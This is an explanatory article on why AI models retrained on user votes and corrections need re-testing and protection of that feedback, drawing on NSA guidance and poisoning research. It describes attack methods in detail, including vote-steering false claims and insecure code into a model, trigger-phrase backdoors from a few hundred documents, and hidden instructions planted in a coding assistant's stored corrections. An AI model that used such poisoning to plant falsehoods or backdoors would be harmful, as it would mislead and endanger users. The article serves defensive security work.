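# Re-testing AI models after new data or user feedback is fed back into them

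## How data and feedback return to a deployed model

Companies that run AI models for the public keep changing them after release. They collect records of how people use a model, along with votes, corrections and complaints, and train the model further on that material. This keeps the model current and brings it closer to what users want, but the model in use may no longer be the one that passed earlier tests. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, advises organisations to check a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data.

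### Weights, training and rewards

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. The developer sets them by training the model, not by hand. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the developer could delete the examples without changing the model's behavior, because their effect is stored in the weights.

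Chatbot developers first train a model on a huge body of general text. OpenAI next trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes how the finished model behaves.

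Some reward signals begin with a person comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Preference tuning then makes responses like the picked one more likely and responses like the other less likely. One common method fits a separate reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that the chance of a person picking response A over response B equals 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead for A means about a 73 percent chance that A is picked, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the original model's weights directly from the pairs.

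### One update, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows updates to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, from user feedback to the live test. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up votes partly because hearts correlated more strongly with people still using the chatbot in their second week, though this doesn't establish causation.

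They then turned the hearts into a reward. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it did not. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10 percent of the data, then trained a small model on a million examples to estimate the chance of a heart. A 0 usually means only that the user didn't leave a heart, so the label doesn't distinguish users who were delighted but just typed their next question from users who were annoyed.

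They then used the reward to train candidate models, which are updated versions that might replace the current one. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training program adjusted the model's weights towards the best-scoring reply, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Every run weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the heart score was weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three candidates to compare. Each run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

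The researchers scored the candidates' replies offline for helpfulness, safety and likelihood of earning a heart. They had some reason to trust the heart score because, across ten model versions, its average on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had tracked the heart rate among live users with a correlation of 0.95. But those versions had not been trained to earn hearts, so their heart rates were easier to predict than those of candidates trained on the score itself. The team then ran an A/B test, which splits live users at random between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and heart rates rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate setting and by 28 percent with the strong one. OpenAI puts its candidates through a similar sequence of offline test sets, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and a small A/B test.

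Once a candidate model is deployed, data collection starts again. Users react to the model's replies, and their reactions become data for the next round of training. This makes the cycle a feedback loop, because the model's replies influence the data it later learns from.

Feedback can also come back as worked examples. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that drafts replies for customer-support staff. Forty employees compared pairs of drafts, chose the better one, and noted whether they had used it and why. They also marked which help documents were relevant and named any that were missing. They did this for more than 5,000 cases. The team used a second language model to judge the examples and remove about a third before training the model that writes the replies. The team also retrained the models that find and rank the help documents. Training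 on a mix of old and new examples, starting from the previous version, worked better than training on new examples alone.

Airbnb's method cut its update cycle from three months to weeks, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Some update cycles are shorter. Engineers retrained models for the voice assistant DuerOS every day on the past week's samples, according to *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours.

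### The agencies' rule

NSA and its partners call for verification and validation "each time new data or user feedback is introduced into the model", and write that such data therefore needs the same security standards as training data. Their document is guidance rather than regulation, and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

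The sentence comes from a passage on six stages in the life of an AI system, which the agencies take from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023). The stages are Plan & Design, Collect & Process Data, Build & Use Model, Verify & Validate, Deploy & Use, and Operate & Monitor. They are listed in order, but feedback returns a system to earlier stages. A user's vote during Deploy & Use is raw data for Collect & Process Data, and training on it repeats Build & Use Model. The rule requires Verify & Validate to be repeated before the altered model returns to Deploy & Use.

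A year earlier, in April 2024, the same agencies and Canada's cyber security centre had advised in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) that anyone moving to a new version of a model should first run a full evaluation of its accuracy, performance and security. They also advised being prepared to return to the last version known to be good. In that document a new version triggers testing, whereas in the 2025 document new data does. The difference matters when a company retrains a model without announcing it and keeps the same product name. The two documents work best together, because the older one is more definite about what to test and the newer one about when.

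In the 2025 document, the agencies also recommend regular retraining on current data to counter data drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs that reduces its accuracy. The rule makes no exception for small updates, so it applies to every such retraining, and operators who follow both pieces of advice will have to test often.

The "therefore" that joins the two halves of the rule is hard to follow, because a changed model would need new tests even if all its data were secure. A better argument appears earlier in the document, where NSA and its partners observe that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. This applies to a user's thumbs-up vote from last week as much as to a document in the original training set.

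### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether the updated model meets its stated specification, including whether anything that used to work has broken. Validation means checking whether the model still serves its purpose for its users in the conditions where they use it. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on AI testing, makes the same distinction and takes its wording from ISO 9000, the family of standards for quality management. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting.

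Suppose a company retrains its customer-service model every month on its own chat logs. The specification might require the model to answer within three seconds, state the correct refund rule on 500 test questions, and never reveal one customer's details to another. The retrained model passes verification on all three requirements. But the logs mark a chat as "resolved" when the customer stops writing, and the company has trained the model to produce resolved chats, so it has learned to give short, confident answers that end the conversation. Customers with unusual problems give up and telephone instead, or take their business elsewhere. Verification misses this because none of the 500 questions covers an unusual problem. To detect it, the company would have to check something outside the specification, such as how many customers with a "resolved" chat call back within a week.

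Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem at Airbnb. They trained the reply-writing model on drafts that staff had rated better or significantly better than the alternative. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures the overlap between the documents the model cites and those a person cites, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. That candidate would have passed a specification that set a minimum only for helpfulness. The team then kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted for their replies, and the scores were 0.718 and 0.137, both above the starting point. An employee's use of a draft is closer to evidence that it serves its purpose than her preference for it over another. Once someone has noticed that citations can get worse, the operator can add a minimum citation score to the specification so that verification catches the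 fault.

Verification and validation often fall to different organisations. NIST points out that a developer knows the model well but seldom knows how resellers and end users apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical knowledge. When a provider updates a model that other companies build on, the provider can verify the update, but those companies have to do much of the validation. Neither check yields certainty, because formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally not feasible for large models. Both therefore rely largely on samples and likelihoods.

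The vocabulary is not settled either. In August 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on the definitions of both terms in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The agencies lean towards security. Under Verify & Validate they list security testing, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and data integrity checks, which don't necessarily show an operator whether customers get their refunds.

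### What counts as feeding data back

The phrase "introduced into the model" is ambiguous because a deployed AI system usually has standing instructions as well as weights, and often a memory and a collection of documents to consult. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts systems into four levels by where any learning after release takes place, including one level for systems that do not learn at all.

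| Level | What changes after release | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that treats every question as its first |
| Within a session | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction from earlier in the same chat |
| Stored memory | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | A chatbot that recalls a user's job from last month |
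| In the weights | The weights themselves, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | A model that keeps training on its own conversations |

The updates at Meta and Airbnb change the weights, but they fit the bottom row badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus mainly on learning that happens continuously and without a developer's decision, so new releases from a provider fall outside that focus. A model that its maker retrains every month is better seen as a series of frozen models, each unchanged for long enough that someone can test it. The agencies' rule best suits this kind of updating.

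On a close reading, the rule concerns changes to a model's weights. Elsewhere in the document, NSA and its partners ask for digital signatures on data used in training and in later processes "that affect model parameters". They also ask for data to be cleaned before any process that adjusts those parameters, which include the weights. In the strict sense, an update is therefore a change to the weights, and it can alter the model's answer to any question.

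The reason for the rule applies to more cases than its wording covers. A test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test, and NIST warns that results go out of date especially fast when the system itself changes. Testers should therefore ask whether anything the system has taken in since its last test could change the answer the next user gets. Learning within a session does not call for a re-test, because its effect disappears when the chat ends. Testers have to cover it before release by trying long conversations.

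A vote that the operator only logs does not change the model's answers, so it calls for no new test. Feedback can still influence which model is released without being used to train it. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart predictor, alongside other checks, to decide which new models to release, including models that never trained on hearts. Logged votes may also be used for training later. The duty to secure them begins before the duty to test, because the agencies want data protected from the moment an organisation takes it in for use with an AI system.

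A correction saved to memory changes a model's later answers without changing its weights. The risk depends on who shares the memory. If a customer tells an assistant that she prefers email and the note is saved only to her account, the risk is small. If the assistant saves one person's claim that "refunds take 30 days" to a memory shared by all customers, a mistake or lie in that claim reaches all of them, and earlier tests of the assistant's refund answers no longer apply.

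Much the same is true of adding a document to a retrieval index, the searchable collection from which a system pulls passages to give the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify retrieval as stored memory but note that some versions span more than one level, because the index changes over time. The new document mainly affects answers to questions for which the search retrieves it, so the operator knows roughly which questions to check. Retraining the models that find and rank documents, however, is an update in the strict sense, even if the model that writes the replies stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues retrained these search models, the share of relevant documents among the top 75 results rose from 63.4 to 70.8 percent.

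A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, fits the rule's wording least because it adds no new data to the weights. It can still affect every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt of a faulty version of GPT-4o late on a Sunday night to tone it down, then began restoring the earlier model the next day. The broader advice in NSA's 2024 document, to test a model thoroughly after modification, fits this case better. If staff rewrite the prompt in response to complaints, user feedback does return to the system, through a person.

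## Why user feedback is a way to tamper with a model

When a developer trains a model on users' votes, corrections and kept edits, members of the public whom it hasn't vetted and can't supervise shape the model's behaviour. If a small amount of feedback is enough to change the model, a few people can change it for everyone. In that case, feedback needs at least as much protection as the original training data.

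The conclusion after "therefore" in the rule from NSA and its partners follows only if we also assume that someone could tamper with the feedback and that the tests might miss it. If tests caught all tampered updates, the developer would discard them and lose only time and money.

Anyone with an account can vote on a model's responses, and some people vote for ones a developer would never approve. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a case from chat logs in which a user praised a model's responses to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. That user may have had no interest in the model's later training, but a developer who counted the praise as approval would teach the model to respond that way again. How much feedback an attacker needs is still an open question.

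### Spam filters and Tay

Email providers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. A spam filter learns partly from messages that users mark as spam or as legitimate, so spammers can open accounts and submit false reports. Elie Bursztein, then head of anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

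In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that attackers could also exploit honest labels. Their simulated spam contained long lists of ordinary words. Users would rightly mark it as spam, and the filter would learn to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless.

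Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case, but it is unclear whether users changed the model itself. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. However, some of the worst messages came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft published little about how Tay learned from its conversations. Researchers have since deliberately corrupted chatbots through the data they learn from, as Tay's users may have done. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a team in 2023 used poisoned data to make chatbots give toxic replies, and could control how toxic they became.

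### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; since revised) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false statements and bad coding habits in a language model. The attacker could only send prompts and vote the model's own responses up or down. Earlier attacks on preference data had mostly assumed an attacker who could write the responses or had access to the training process.

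A vote can only reinforce something the model has already written, and models seldom volunteer the exact falsehood an attacker wants. The researchers got round this by prompting the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then votes the false statement up and the true one down. This works best when each statement appears about half the time, because the attacker can't vote for a statement that never appears, and voting for one that always appears teaches the model almost nothing. Adding an ordinary question about the subject to the prompt helps the effect carry over to other people who ask that question.

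In trials, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the false statement 43 percent of the time. Two smaller open models, Qwen and Zephyr, produced it 47 percent and 68 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers did not retrain GPT-5, so its result shows only that a strong model will produce a false statement that an attacker can vote for.

For the main experiments, the researchers retrained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples. Ten percent came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The training method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response. One of the false claims was that an invented word named an African jungle animal. The model picked this claim over the correct statement 5 percent of the time before retraining and 51 percent afterwards, or 65 percent when the attacker's prompts had included the ordinary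 question. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60 percent, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

The test offered only two answers, so a model guessing at random would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5 to 51 percent therefore shows that the model stopped reliably avoiding the false answer, but not that it learned to pick it. The 65 percent result is a clearer sign of learning because it is above chance.

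Hillel and colleagues also promoted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The model went from choosing these headlines 34 percent of the time to 81 percent. Their third target was code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. After training, the model chose the unsafe version in 53 percent of two-way choices. It also wrote the unsafe version in 60 percent of open-ended coding tasks, which are closer to how people use a coding assistant.

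When asked open-ended questions about the invented animal and the false news, by contrast, the retrained model went back to its original answers, even with up to 5,000 training examples and as many as 40 percent of them poisoned. False claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, where they were in 16 percent of answers. Half of the examples in that run were poisoned, a share that few attackers could supply of a large company's feedback.

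The attack was also weaker under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning that uses no reward model. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to KTO's, but they report only 11 percent for two-way choices and 5 percent for open-ended answers. They assembled the attack data with a script and did not test a commercial system, where filters might remove poisoned votes. The experiments therefore show what such votes do in training, but not whether they would reach it.

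### Dilution

Developers have seen user votes as low-risk because they assumed that honest votes outweigh malicious ones, that preference tuning affects only a model's style, and that users cannot write the text a model trains on. The first assumption matters most, since a popular chatbot has millions of users.

Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of financial news with 10,000 honest examples. After training on this mixture, the model picked the false headline 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. Across many mixtures, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that poisoned votes all push the model's weights in the same direction, while honest votes about other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect of the poisoned ones.

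Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern on a far larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training text that taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

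Souly and colleagues then looked at fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which is closer to an update. They taught a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. The attackers in these tests could write whole training examples, though, and the behaviours were simple. The paper leaves open whether more complex behaviours would take more data.

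Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, found a similar weakness in a code-completion system they built to keep training on its users' corrections. They fed it five batches of data in turn, the last of which contained about 85,000 samples, nine of them poisoned. Each attack tied a cue in the user's code to a suggestion the attacker wanted to spread. When the cue was present, the model suggested an outdated and insecure encryption protocol 69 percent of the time, an advertisement 21 percent of the time, and a fake software library 29 percent of the time.

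Theory at first seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to impose a complete target behaviour on a simplified model. For single replies and a separate reward model, a sufficient number is

(λw² + 2nw) / 0.28,

rounded up, where n is the number of honest pairs, w is the size of the reward weights the attacker wants to impose, and λ is a training setting that discourages large weights. This number grows in step with the honest data. With w equal to 1 and λ close to zero, it comes to about seven poisoned pairs for every honest one.

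In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) interpret this as showing that attackers need very many poisoned pairs. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the number of pairs needed, so far fewer might be enough. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it falls as the amount of honest data grows and becomes meaningless for large datasets. They also assume an attacker who wants to control everything the model does, whereas the attackers in the experiments wanted to change one thing.

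Yang and colleagues derive a more useful minimum number of votes for an attacker who reverses existing votes instead of adding new ones. In DPO, each vote pulls on the model's weights, and training settles where the pulls balance. The attacker therefore has to cancel G, the pull that the honest data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants. In the paper's simplified analysis, reversing one vote changes the total pull by at most 2β, where β is a training setting, so the attacker must reverse at least G/(2β) votes.

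Suppose β is 0.1 and each honest vote on the attacker's subject pulls the model away from the target with a strength of 0.01. If 10,000 honest votes do this, G is 100 and the attacker must reverse at least 500 votes. If only 200 votes concern the subject and the others have no effect on it, G is 2 and the minimum drops to 10, however many other votes there are.

This suggests that honest feedback dilutes poison on the same subject but does little against poison on other subjects, which would reconcile the theory with the experiments. A model would then be fairly safe on questions that thousands of people vote on every week, but vulnerable on an invented animal, an obscure software library or a trigger phrase that nobody else uses. The weakest of the three attacks by Sun and colleagues fits this pattern because it relied on a widely used plotting library, but three attacks are too few to establish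 the pattern.

Honest users dilute an attacker's feedback only if they vote, and those who vote may be a tiny fraction of all users. Hearts are so rare at Meta that an attacker who gives a hundred of them adds as many as ordinary users leave on about 100,000 messages.

Some attacks may still need more poisoned data than anyone could realistically supply. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* mentions an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback whose own authors thought the amount required might be impractical. The evidence on how much is needed is strongest for simple behaviours and narrow subjects.

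Honest data can also weaken the effect of poison. When Sun and colleagues poisoned the first of their five batches instead of the last, the smallest dose lost all its effect after two honest batches. With a hundred times as much poison, two of the three attacks still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after four honest batches. Repeating the smallest dose in the fifth batch restored most of its lost effect. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further clean training slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

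NSA and its partners recommend adding honest data to "outnumber" poisoned samples if there are only a few of them. These experiments give little support for doing this within a single round of training. It works better over several rounds, as long as the attacker doesn't come back.

### How deep preference tuning goes

Preference tuning can plant facts in a model. Developers use it mostly to adjust tone, helpfulness and safety, which has encouraged the belief that it leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. Hillel and colleagues tested this belief by giving the attacker full control over the poisoned examples. With the same 10 percent of poisoned data, the model picked the false claim in 97 percent of two-way choices and stated it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. The ordinary user's weak open-ended results reflect that user's limited control more than any limit of the training method.

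Whether the attack works also depends on what the model could do beforehand. Zephyr had presumably been trained on plenty of code that skips security checks, so the votes only had to make an existing habit more common. With the invented animal, the votes had to overcome the model's tendency to say that no such animal exists. Hillel and colleagues give this as the reason the ordinary user's attack worked in open-ended coding tasks but not in open-ended questions about the animal. If they are right, developers should worry less about invented facts than about bad habits that a model already has and usually suppresses.

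A model can also learn to rank a response highly without learning to write it. The clearest figures come from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which trained two models with DPO on data in which 10 percent of the pairs favoured the attacker's response. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the models favoured that response from under 7 percent to about 99 percent. Yet on new prompts, one model wrote such responses only 30 percent of the time and the other only 7 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happens because DPO rewards a gap between two responses, which can widen while the attacker's response remains unlikely.

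Reinforcement learning can narrow the difference between ranking replies and writing them, because it searches the model's own output for the replies that score best. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that favoured replies praising or criticising a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees. These pairs made up 1 to 5 percent of the data. On average, the resulting reward models scored the attacker's replies above the ones people had originally preferred in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, so checking the reward model alone would not have revealed the attack.

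The team then had a language model write 32 replies to each prompt, trained it on the highest-scoring one, and did this three times. In 18 of 24 cases, the model mentioned the target with the intended sentiment increasingly often. In ten cases, all of them favourable, at least 95 percent of its top-scoring replies did so, sometimes when the question had nothing to do with the target. A developer would soon notice a chatbot that praised one soft drink in nearly every reply, so a practical attack would have to be subtler. The language model had also been trained directly on some of the attacker's replies, which an ordinary voter could not have arranged.

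### Who writes the training text

When a chatbot collects only votes, users can steer the training text but cannot write it. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, this restriction cut the attacker's success in two-way choices from 97 to 65 percent and stopped the false claims from spreading to open-ended answers at realistic amounts of poison.

Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can influence only the reward model will probably succeed only if the language model already mentions the target in the desired way in more than about 5 percent of its replies. Below that rate, the language model seldom produces such a reply for reinforcement learning to reward. The random-choice method avoids this problem for prompts that the attacker writes, but a developer who generates replies to other people's prompts, as Meta did with its heart score, gives the attacker fewer opportunities.

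Many products don't have this restriction. Coding assistants can learn from users' edits to suggested code, so an attacker can write the training text directly. Sun and colleagues relied on this. One of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned comes from Reddit, where the public both writes the posts and votes on them.

Written feedback can do harm even if the model's weights don't change. Sun and colleagues also rebuilt Jigsaw, a coding assistant that stores users' corrections and, for each new request, shows the model similar ones as examples. They submitted 94 corrections containing hidden instructions, and the system's quality filters accepted 88. When other users made related requests, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 0.6 to 8.8 percent of cases, depending on the attack and on how the system searched its examples. Those rates are low, but the attack needed no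 training run and could take effect as soon as the system stored the corrections.

### Feedback compared with the original training data

Attackers can also tamper with the original training data. NSA and its partners point out that some public datasets are lists of web addresses whose owners have let them lapse. Anyone who buys enough of those addresses can change what the dataset contains, in one case for as little as 60 dollars. A developer who checked user feedback but took in unchecked web pages would therefore gain little.

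Sun and colleagues explain that feedback gives an attacker some advantages over web pages. Someone who sends feedback can choose which product to attack, instead of planting a poisoned page and waiting for whichever developer collects it. They can also submit harmless samples first to learn what the product's filters let through, check after the next update whether the attack worked, and adjust it if it didn't. Frequent updates make this easier, and on Cursor's fastest schedule an attacker could run several such trials a day.

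An attacker may need only a few accounts. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten would be enough to manipulate a coding assistant with 100,000 users who share their data, if every account contributes equally. That estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the feedback. If the number of samples matters more than the share, as Souly and colleagues found, ten accounts might also be enough for a product with a million such users. A single busy account could supply nine samples in an afternoon.

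Defences against deliberate tampering with preference data are still at an early stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a lack of research on training methods that withstand it, and proposes some methods. Developers have an advantage with feedback that they lack with web pages, because every vote and correction arrives through their own product, usually from an account whose history they can examine.

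## What the same security handling requires, and where it does not fit

NSA and its partners mostly describe controls for datasets that an organisation downloads, buys or collects itself. User votes, by contrast, are created every day by members of the public. Controls that protect stored data work for votes with little change, but operators need a substitute for controls that rely on choosing a trustworthy source.

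### Protecting stored votes

A provenance record for a vote would list the account that cast it, the time, the prompt and response, the model version that wrote the response, and every training run that later used the vote. If an operator later learns that an account was malicious, the record would show which updates used its votes, but not who controlled the account or why they voted that way.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from data that almost certainly changes if the data does. M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), guidance from an industry group that fights spam and online abuse, calls for hashing all training data and checking the hashes at training time. This works well against attackers who buy lapsed web addresses and replace the pages, because the dataset's curator saw the original page and could record its hash. A feedback vote has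 no earlier, trusted version to compare it with, so a vote that was false when it arrived will still pass the check. NSA and its partners acknowledge this problem for data crawled from the web, but not for feedback.

A digital signature also identifies the signer. The holder of a secret key computes a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that data. The agencies want the original preference data to be signed, and they want anyone who revises it to sign the revision. If an employee changes a label from "helpful" to "unsafe", the original keeps its signature and the employee signs the new label.

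Suppose a user votes up a correct answer about refunds, and the company's server signs the vote on arrival. An intruder who later reverses the vote in the database can't produce a matching signature without the key, so the vote fails the check before training. The agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the database when this happens. But if an attacker opens an account and votes up a false answer, the server signs that vote too. It passes the check because the signature only shows that the vote hasn't changed since it arrived, not that it was honest.

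Signatures are still worth having because they would expose preference labels reversed in storage. *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which reversing only 0.3 percent of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defences. Signatures would not stop the attack by Hillel and colleagues, however, because the attacker casts votes in the ordinary way.

M3AAWG also recommends signing the data from each source separately and checking at training time that the signature has not been revoked. An operator that treats each account as a source could then exclude a bad account's data from the next training run. The current model's weights would still reflect what it had already learned from that data.

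Append-only storage accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so nobody can quietly remove or rewrite a vote. It doesn't ensure that the votes themselves are genuine. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 150,000 ratings from a public rating system for AI agents on three blockchains, which are append-only public ledgers. The ledgers recorded the ratings accurately, but most ratings were impossible to verify. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The researchers also flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as coordinated because their accounts had received their first money from the same source. Sharing a funder doesn't prove manipulation, since one service might fund many honest users.

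Access controls limit who can read, change or delete stored votes and who can start a training run. They can't limit who votes unless the operator gives up public feedback. They also do little about an insider whose job is to choose the voters. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) showed in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that such a person could steer a model without changing any judgments. The insider uses past ratings to predict who will be strict about which subjects, then gives each item to people likely to rate it the way the insider wants. The raters still answer honestly and rate as many items as before.

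The researchers simulated this with recorded ratings of chatbot safety, three from each of 104 people. The share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16 to 72 percent with one division of the data, but only from 0 to 5 percent with another. Every rating in such a dataset could still carry a valid signature. In a separate task on hazards in videos, the insider had less influence when a public rule that ignored past ratings determined some of the assignments. Provenance records should therefore include whom the product asked for a rating, the rule it used to choose them, and who answered.

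### Cleaning the data before each run

NSA and its partners want the data cleaned before each run, which includes filtering it and removing statistical outliers. This keeps the remaining votes within limits the operator has chosen, but does not show that they are honest. An unusual vote may come from the only user who asked about a rare disease, and an attacker can make false votes look ordinary.

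The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* avoids having to identify false votes. It gives each pair of responses a score

s = β × d,

where β is a training setting and d is the distance between the two responses when a program represents each as a list of numbers. The score measures how much reversing the vote would change the training. It is the same whichever response the voter picked, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the vote. The method then deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the operator's estimate of the largest possible number of false votes.

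The researchers tested this on 160,000 pairs and reversed 30 percent of them, a deliberately severe attack. They then measured how much the model's choices differed from those of a model trained on honest data. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, deleting them cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker was steering the model towards a chosen behaviour, the best version of the defence reached 0.118, while a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model achieved 0.130 without deleting anything.

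With smaller attacks, losing honest data could do more harm than the attack. That is a serious weakness for user feedback, where an attacker might supply a few hundred votes among millions. The operator also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method throws away more honest votes. The guarantee covers only a simplified kind of model.

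### Replacing the authoritative source

The agencies advise organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible. Public feedback can't meet that standard, because operators collect it to learn what ordinary users think. The nearest alternative in the guidance is to look for consensus, which it advises for web-crawled data. For example, a developer might trust an image's caption only if the image appears with the same caption on many websites.

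An operator could similarly require several unrelated accounts to agree before training the model on a preference. On an obscure subject, though, the attacker's accounts may be the only voters. The operator could refuse to train on preferences about subjects with too few voters, but users with unusual questions would then have no influence on the model.

Verified accounts and caps on votes make an attack more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of attacking Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. If an attacker needs N votes, each account may cast m, and an account costs c, the accounts cost

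⌈N/m⌉ × c,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Verification by phone number or social media login raises c, and a cap lowers m. Most honest users already have a phone number or a social media account, although some may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 votes, which Hillel and colleagues found was enough to shift a small model's choices between two headlines. The account prices below are invented for illustration.

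| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.50 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 20 votes | 5 | $2.50 | $25 |
| 5 votes | 20 | $10 | $100 |
| 1 vote | 100 | $50 | $500 |

Caps also discard honest votes. If 9,000 users cast two votes each and 1,000 enthusiasts cast 40 each, a cap of five votes per user cuts the total from 58,000 to 23,000.

The cap should be a number of votes rather than a share of the data. Capping each account at 0.1 percent of a 100,000-vote batch would let one account cast all 100 votes. The cap also has to apply across updates. If it resets with each update, an account limited to five votes can cast 100 over 20 updates, which takes about four days on Cursor's fastest schedule. Training on honest votes in between might weaken the attack.

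Having to spend $500 wouldn't deter a company that wanted a chatbot to recommend its product. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that limits on each account's activity have helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses. He suggests giving each further report from the same user less weight instead of setting a fixed cap. A cap may help mainly because an attacker with 100 accounts leaves more traces than an attacker with one.

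Operators can look for those traces in shared payment sources, as Xiong and colleagues did, or in shared internet addresses and voting patterns. The Chatbot Arena researchers compared each user's votes with those of typical users. This exposed attackers who voted at random whenever their target model wasn't involved, but not attackers who voted in line with the site's public ranking instead. Adding random errors to the published ranking made this second group detectable, but it also made the ranking less accurate. Someone attacking a chatbot could similarly hide by voting sensibly on everything except the target subject.

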